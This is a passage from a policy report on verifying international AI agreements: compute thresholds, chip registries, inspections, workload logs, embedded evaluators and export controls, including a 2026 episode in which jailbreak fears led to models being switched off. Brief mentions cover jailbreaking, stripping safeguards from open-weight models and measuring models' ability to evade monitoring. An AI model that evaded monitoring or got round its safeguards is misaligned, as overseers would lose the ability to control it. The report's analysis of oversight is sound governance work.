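Checking starts with owners declaring their large groups of chips, where the chips are and what they are running. Someone must then confirm the declaration and establish what the chips are really doing and whether the rules allow it. Someone must also detect undeclared activity, on known chips or at a hidden site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the whole process is about as strong as its weakest step. If inspectors would catch 90% of false records but only 30% of hidden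 data centres, a determined cheat would build a hidden data centre.

### Why large training runs are easier to detect

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. At 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an Nvidia H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer could use 32,000 chips for 90 days or 96,000 for 30 days. The table assumes a 90-day run and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which covers the chip and its share of the server, network and cooling.

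| Size of run (operations) | Chip-days | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2,900 | 32 | 45 kW |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 320 | 450 kW |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (estimate for GPT-6 Astra) | 27 million | 300,000 | 420 MW |

Thirty-two chips fit in four servers, which an ordinary office building could house. A cluster of 32,000 chips requires about $1 billion of chips at $30,000 each, a large grid connection, a cooling plant and a supplier willing to sell that many. Using a smaller cluster for longer is impractical, because 1,000 chips would take about eight years to finish the same run. Baker and colleagues therefore confine their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

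### Registries, satellites and inspections

The main methods differ in what they can establish and in how much they expose.

| Method | What it can show | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips, and where | Expansion plans and the location of sites | Feasible for new chips, but no international registry exists |
| Satellite images and power data | Location, size and growth of large sites | Few, because the owner gives no access | In use now |
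| Site inspection | Whether the declared hardware is there | Hardware design and site security | Familiar from arms control, but new to AI |
| Workload records | What the chips did | Models, data and research plans | Companies can keep logs now, but rivals can't yet trust them |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company's practice matches its promises | Almost everything the company knows | Began at Anthropic in 2026 |
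| Whistleblower protection | Hidden projects and false records | Whatever the employee knows | Some laws exist |

A registry would track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so the accounting could start there. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner of a million chips had secretly moved 1% of them, a check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The missing 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors who repeated the check every few months would probably discover the loss before the run finished.

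Chips sold before the registry began are harder to trace. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also warn that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Including these cards would extend the registry to people who play video games.

Satellite images can reveal a large site without its owner's help. Cottier and Bye used them to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, but their range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, would be too wide to enforce a limit of 100,000. Images also don't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. If they were all used for training, Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at the central estimate of 81,000. Images would become less useful if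 developers learned to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which Harack and colleagues assume will happen.

Inspectors can enter data centers, count the chips and compare them with the registry, install cameras, and put seals on equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access like this can often make up for verification technology that isn't ready. But inspectors can't tell what a rack of chips is computing by looking at it.

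Governments and companies have often resisted inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to inspection delayed arms control, and how the treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Hosts can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by escorting inspectors, and Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI facilities away from military sites so that inspectors visiting the facilities do not see those sites.

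### Records of what the chips did

To find out how a company uses its chips, an outsider needs records of the jobs they run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a procedure with four steps:

1. The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and which model or data it involved.
2. The company sorts the jobs by purpose, converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
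3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, a company that slows down cuts the share of compute it spends on improving capabilities from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Logs of compute use could show this split, and also whether a company had kept to a waiting period before using a new model for research.

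Sorting the jobs is difficult because much research makes models both safer and more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that works even when companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as improving capabilities than miss work that does improve them.

Dean and Larsen think that a determined company could get around the basic procedure, but that extra measures could cut the error to about 6%. If that were 6% of all compute, a company with a million H100s could still misreport 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 48 days.

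Logs also contain the secrets that companies and states most want to protect, and Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the logs without revealing those secrets. While a data centre runs, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that identify a file without disclosing its contents. Later, the owner takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. If the files match the strings, they are genuine. Software that both sides have examined then tests whether the work followed the rules, and only the answer leaves the building. Trusted chips could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run to check that the results are the same.

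Some of this already works on a small scale. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on one another's private data. They used confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that keeps data hidden while a program uses it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against the American or Chinese intelligence services. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in such features on its own and AMD's chips, which supports his caution.

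Better security built into the chips would take years to spread, because owners would have to replace the chips they have. Separate devices could be in place sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would sit on a data centre's link to the outside world and record a fingerprint of all the data that passed through. This would make it harder to get the results of a secret job out unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the job itself.

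Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool chips for a common project, while detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after those five years. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run, but they expect that cheaters could get around the hardware methods until engineers have built many prototypes and tried to break them. The two studies share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. If five years is about right, governments that wait for a treaty before developing verification tools will have nothing to check it with, which is a good reason to start on the tools first, as the July statement requests.

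### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator with employee-like access can read internal documents, question researchers and compare a company's public promises with what its staff do. Amodei calls this the key step in making commitments on pace verifiable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

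The best early evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but the evaluators could disclose that it had done so and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

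These rules are better than a simple confidentiality agreement, because readers know that something is missing and how much it matters. Readers still have to trust the evaluators, though. The American public might, but the Chinese government would have less reason to accept an American organisation's word about an American company, especially if it could not see the evidence. Even with access, both the evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to weigh much of the redacted material, because it had several plausible interpretations.

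The assessment measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company had no limit on its research speed at the time, so the assessment tested evaluators' access more than enforcement. Nobody yet knows what would happen if an evaluator found a violation that the company wanted to hide, and Karpf's objection that bank supervisors have legal authority still applies.

### Whistleblowers

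A secret training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. Suppose 200 employees know about a violation and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. With 20 employees, it falls to 18%. These figures are only illustrative, and a government that picked loyal staff could reduce the chance much further. As AI takes over more research, fewer people will need to know about a secret project, so whistleblowing will probably become less effective just as recursive self-improvement makes it more important.

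Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods ready to use. They suggest narrow, non-public channels, so that an employee can report a violation without publishing a company's designs. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. California already protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but its law would not protect an employee in another country whose government is breaking the agreement.

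### Compute no longer tracks capability closely

Chips are easy to count, but better algorithms keep increasing what a given number of them can do. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that now takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days would take 5,400 next year, 890 the year after and 150 the year after that, which could fit in a few rooms instead of a large data centre. Better chips would reduce the number further.

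Small projects may not benefit that quickly. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a method makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An estimate based on the largest models would then exaggerate how fast a small hidden cluster could catch up.

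Existing compute thresholds already miss important models. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June.

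The disclosure worried backslashN (2026), who wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that unmonitored clusters might soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models and that the strongest probably took more computation. Both points are reasonable. A run of 10²⁵ operations still takes 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which is a lot to hide, but far more organisations can afford that than can afford 32,000.

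Regulators could instead measure the models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.7, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.1.

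Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. A company could also shift the number by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. And a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

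| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as almost the same model. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. A shared test would make the levels comparable, but only as long as nobody trained on it.

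The rate at which loss falls can also change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If governments had set a limit in early 2026 that allowed a year of progress at the old rate, OpenAI would have reached it in about seven weeks.

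The reason for the change is uncertain. AI may have helped speed up the research, but gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly catch-up and may not last.

Measures of capability have not always matched loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning. That change barely showed up in loss. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models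 differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A regulator who watched only one of these measures would have missed one of the two accelerations.

Anthropic now plans to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Compute would still help decide which developers to examine. For example, a developer able to train a model with 10²⁵ operations might have to admit evaluators and keep logs, with tests of its models determining what it may do next. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold forever, because violations get cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

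### How far nuclear safeguards are a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most experience of checking a dangerous technology with civilian uses. States declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors try to detect quickly the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's tools with a possible AI counterpart. A chip registry would resemble the material accounts, and data centres could also have seals and cameras.

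The IAEA also learned that even good inspections of declared sites prove little about undeclared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while they were regularly inspecting its declared material. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors similar access from the start.

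The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in several ways. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but a compute threshold would have to fall by five-sixths every year if it lost relevance at the rate implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. A training run leaves no trace like the particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces where uranium has been enriched. A data centre can also switch from serving customers to training a banned model without any visible change. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and exempts them from the inspections it requires of others, whereas an agreement on the pace of AI development would have to bind the strongest AI powers above all.

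The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is closer in that respect, because it bound the United States and the Soviet Union equally. For 13 years it let each side station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. They could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile without learning everything that went on inside the factory. A trained model is much harder to stop at the gate, because someone can send it over a cable or carry it out on a few hard drives.

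## Who decides who gets advanced chips and models?

Trained models are easy to copy, so controlling who has them requires different methods from controlling who has chips. Access to advanced AI comes in four forms, and different parties can deny each one.

| Form of access | Who can refuse it | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Chip companies, and the US government through export licences | Rarely, once the chips have arrived |
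| Renting computing services | Cloud companies, and the governments that regulate them | Yes, almost at once |
| Using a model over the internet | The developer, and the governments that regulate it | Yes, almost at once |
| Holding a model's weights (its trained parameters) | The developer, until it publishes them | No, after publication |

A hospital with its own chips and an open-weight model can keep using both whatever happens abroad, but one that uses a model over the internet depends on the model's developer, the cloud company that hosts it and the governments with power over either.

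### How export controls work

An export control bans the sale of a listed item to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, unless the government grants a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for most technology with both civilian and military uses. A seller has to work out how the rules classify its product, where the product is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If any of the answers triggers a control, the seller applies for a licence, which BIS can grant, with or without conditions, or refuse.

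The controls also apply outside the United States. They cover AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology to make them, and they still apply when a foreign owner resells a chip. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export.

The Commerce Department can also tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that a 2018 law permits these "is-informed" letters, and that the department has often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

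### American chip policy since 2022

The United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with links between chips slow enough to stay within the limits. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to cover the H800.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. About 120 other countries faced national caps of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which they could raise by making agreements with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

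Chip companies and partner governments protested the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them and promised a replacement. It formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients, notes that companies did not know in the meantime which parts were still valid.

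Policy on sales to China also changed direction. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. By July 2026, more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

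Until the rules changed again on November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in another country. The new rule requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an embargoed country. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

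The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A company that rented all of that capacity would need just over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough for ordinary business, but not enough at any one centre to train a competitive model quickly.

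The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sold there may end up in China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore import chips into Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

Different parts of the American government seem to have wanted different things. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote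 the stricter rule on renting. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) points out that the announcement came as Trump was preparing to meet President Xi Jinping. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the rule was a lasting security measure or something to trade away.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have limited China's hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that China's production of AI chips was 1% to 4% of America's in 2025 and would be 1% to 2% in 2026. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

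How much the shortage has slowed Chinese models is less clear. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and can fully substitute for chips, China's roughly sevenfold disadvantage in compute equals about 13 months of progress. But Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

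One reason may be that Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be nearly nine times the operating power of Huawei's Horinger site. Others have copied American models through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Limiting chips does little to stop this, because distillation relies on access to the models.

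Critics of the controls argue that they created a protected market for Chinese chips. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said his company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. He had a commercial interest, but Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei.

But China began trying to replace foreign chips well before the controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, eight years before the first American restrictions on AI chips. The negligible H200 deliveries, which Li attributes to scrutiny in Beijing as well as in Washington, also suggest that selling more American chips might not end the effort.

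Current evidence suggests that export controls have done more to restrict China's supply of computing power than to increase its production of substitutes. That could change if Chinese factories overcome their lack of advanced lithography machines, which are also restricted. The United States would then have lost its Chinese customers and its influence over them.

### The model-access episode of 2026

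The American government also began to control access to models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House drafted an order on testing such models. The draft gave the government access up to 90 days before release. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and technology executives. According to Lawfare, some people involved feared that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system.

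On June 2 Trump signed a version that called for a "voluntary framework" and cut the limit to 30 days.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

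The government soon let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On June 30 it withdrew the licence requirement, and access to Fable returned on July 1. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to let the government test future models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

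OpenAI changed its own plans during the standoff. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. The government approved a general release on July 8.

The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. He wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

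Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that published the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The argument is more convincing because it also has support from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the June order as a preapproval system in practice.

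The main objection is that the order gives the government no legal power to require approval, and an article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to require it without a legal basis. No developer has tested that argument, and Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a legal fight because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But if a company waits for permission because it has seen a rival lose two products, it is in practice under a licensing system.

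### What improvised rules do to trust

A normal licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. Anthropic's customers had none of these when they lost Fable for 18 days. By comparison, a typical cloud contract that promises 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. A foreign bank or ministry now has to consider that the US government might switch off an American model without warning, for reasons it keeps secret.

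The uncertainty also affects American companies. After the June events, some people in the industry wished for a return to regulation like President Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress notes that the government could secretly approve one political party as an early user and exclude the other, or delay a company that had offended the president.

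The best defence of the government's action is its speed. Writing a regulation takes months, and if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, waiting would have been reckless. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided he discloses the decision and courts can review it. This would let the government act quickly while removing much of the uncertainty.

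The November chip rule was better in this respect, because BIS published it with a numerical threshold and invited comments for 60 days. But the rule took effect immediately, and Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes contestable claims in it about the legality of existing data-centre deals.

### Open-weight models limit what anyone can refuse

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on these models work only at certain points, because nobody can recall published weights. A government can control the chips needed to run a model or try to prevent publication of its weights. Preventing publication may be difficult in the United States. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating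 open-weight models. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that courts have also not settled whether weights count as speech.

What access controls can achieve depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka estimates the lag at about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyberattack abilities at six to seven months. If a government restricts a closed model, people who want its abilities can probably find them in an open-weight model within about half a year. That may be long enough to repair the most important software, but a permanent ban on access would fail.

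The House committees wrote that China's models were no longer safely six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is hardly different from six months. More importantly, these abilities can no longer be withdrawn, since anyone can remove a published model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

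The committees spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and good enough, and neither has paid a Chinese developer anything.

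The committees compare this to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove, but the comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if China stops publishing new ones, as Beijing has reportedly considered doing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months, but that is a much smaller job than rebuilding a phone network. Hidden flaws are a better reason for concern, because a company can adapt and rename a model until its customers no longer know where it came from.

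The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American open-weight models that can compete with them. This would reduce American dependence on China. It would also give everyone, including Chinese developers, more free American models to study.

### A compute coalition of democracies

The compute coalition that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would widen access by building data centres across allied countries. Their financial model compares ten countries as sites for a 100-megawatt data centre. In the United States, such a site would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The model estimates how much various changes would reduce that value, including these:

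| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The United Arab Emirates and the United States rank highest, mainly because projects there take only about 22 and 24 months. Germany, the slowest, ranks last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, while building a year faster would move India from fifth to second. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than subsidize projects.

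Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the coalition as a loose network without a formal organisation. Together, the United States, its main allies and India generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone, and well over China's total. The Gulf states also have energy and capital, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying on them. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

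Members could tax and inspect the data centres they hosted, and even a small share of the world's compute would give them some bargaining power. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that hosting the hardware does not in itself give a country control of a model. The order against Anthropic, issued in the month their paper appeared, applied even to citizens of close allies. An ally that joined the coalition for secure access would want a guarantee against another such order, but the Trump administration has given little sign of offering one.

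### Pooled compute for middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different arrangement for countries with strong economies and research but no frontier developer to match those of the United States or China. The paper, by 29 researchers and policy experts, was published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025. It argues that countries adopting foreign models become dependent on suppliers, who can restrict access, copy their data or raise prices, while those that do without them fall behind economically and militarily.

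Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways out:

| Strategy | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Near the frontier at low initial cost | The supplier can cut off access |
| Adopt open-weight models | Cheap and less dependent | Behind the frontier, and releases may stop |
| Support a national champion | Some independence | Expensive, and each country duplicates the others' work |
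| Develop models together | Shared costs and guaranteed access | Members have to agree on how to run it |

They favour joint development because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. Ten countries that train one model together can each pay a tenth of the training cost, whereas the cost of running the model grows with use. They cite projections that the hardware for a leading training cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025.

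The partners would start far behind the United States. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had AI compute equal to about 79,000 H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues count on five European "Gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 chips, by 2027. If each chip matched an H100 and all five sites could work as one, the sites could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about 54 days. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that nobody had begun building any of them.

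Even with pooling, the partnership would still buy most of its chips from American companies, and American export controls apply to advanced chips worldwide. Abecassis and colleagues accept that members can't end every dependence at once and want to concentrate on models first. That would protect members if a developer withdrew its model, as Anthropic had to in June, but not if the US government refused them new chips.

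### Public compute and the countries outside both groups

Many governments have chosen the less ambitious option of public compute, which is computing power that a government owns or subsidises for researchers and small companies. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. By late 2025, India was offering more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Many users share these chips, so the schemes are better suited to research and models for local languages than to frontier training. The schemes reduce dependence on a few cloud companies, but officials then decide which projects get computing time.

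Countries outside the two proposed groups have reason to distrust both. Brazil and Indonesia are democracies, yet the November rule made their companies apply for licences that American companies don't need. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has urged middle powers to form their own coalitions, and France and the Emirates are planning a joint data-centre project worth more than $30 billion.

China offers these countries a different arrangement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declares that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive blocs that hold others back. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. This is attractive to a country that can't afford a frontier model and doesn't expect to be invited into an American-led group, and free Chinese models give such a country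 something it can already use.

China's motives are partly self-interested, and a country that adopts Chinese models to avoid depending on the United States may come to depend on China instead. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that users would find it hard to leave. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

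### When a club reduces rivalry

Clubs generally reduce competition among their members, who can share costs and stop bidding against one another for data centres. Relations between a club and outsiders depend partly on how close the contest becomes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a clear democratic lead would relieve the pressure to neglect safety, which fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a middle-power project that reached the frontier would add another competitor, and in that model extra competitors usually increase the risk. China could also respond to a democratic coalition by forming its own, so that the same number of countries would compete in two larger teams, each with more resources.

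When a group of countries restricts trade with outsiders, the terms on which outsiders can join also matter. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom. The Soviet Union could not join on any terms it would have accepted, so it copied IBM's computers, fell further behind and remained a rival. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also restricted trade with outsiders, in chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But any country could join by accepting limits on those chemicals, and a fund helped poorer members comply. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

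An AI club could work similarly if it offered chips and computing services to any country that accepted its safety rules and inspections. China would have to believe that complying would bring access, and the United States would have to stop using chips to keep China behind. Neither the Carnegie coalition nor the Oxford partnership offers China a way to join.

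## Would a joint international project or agency do better?

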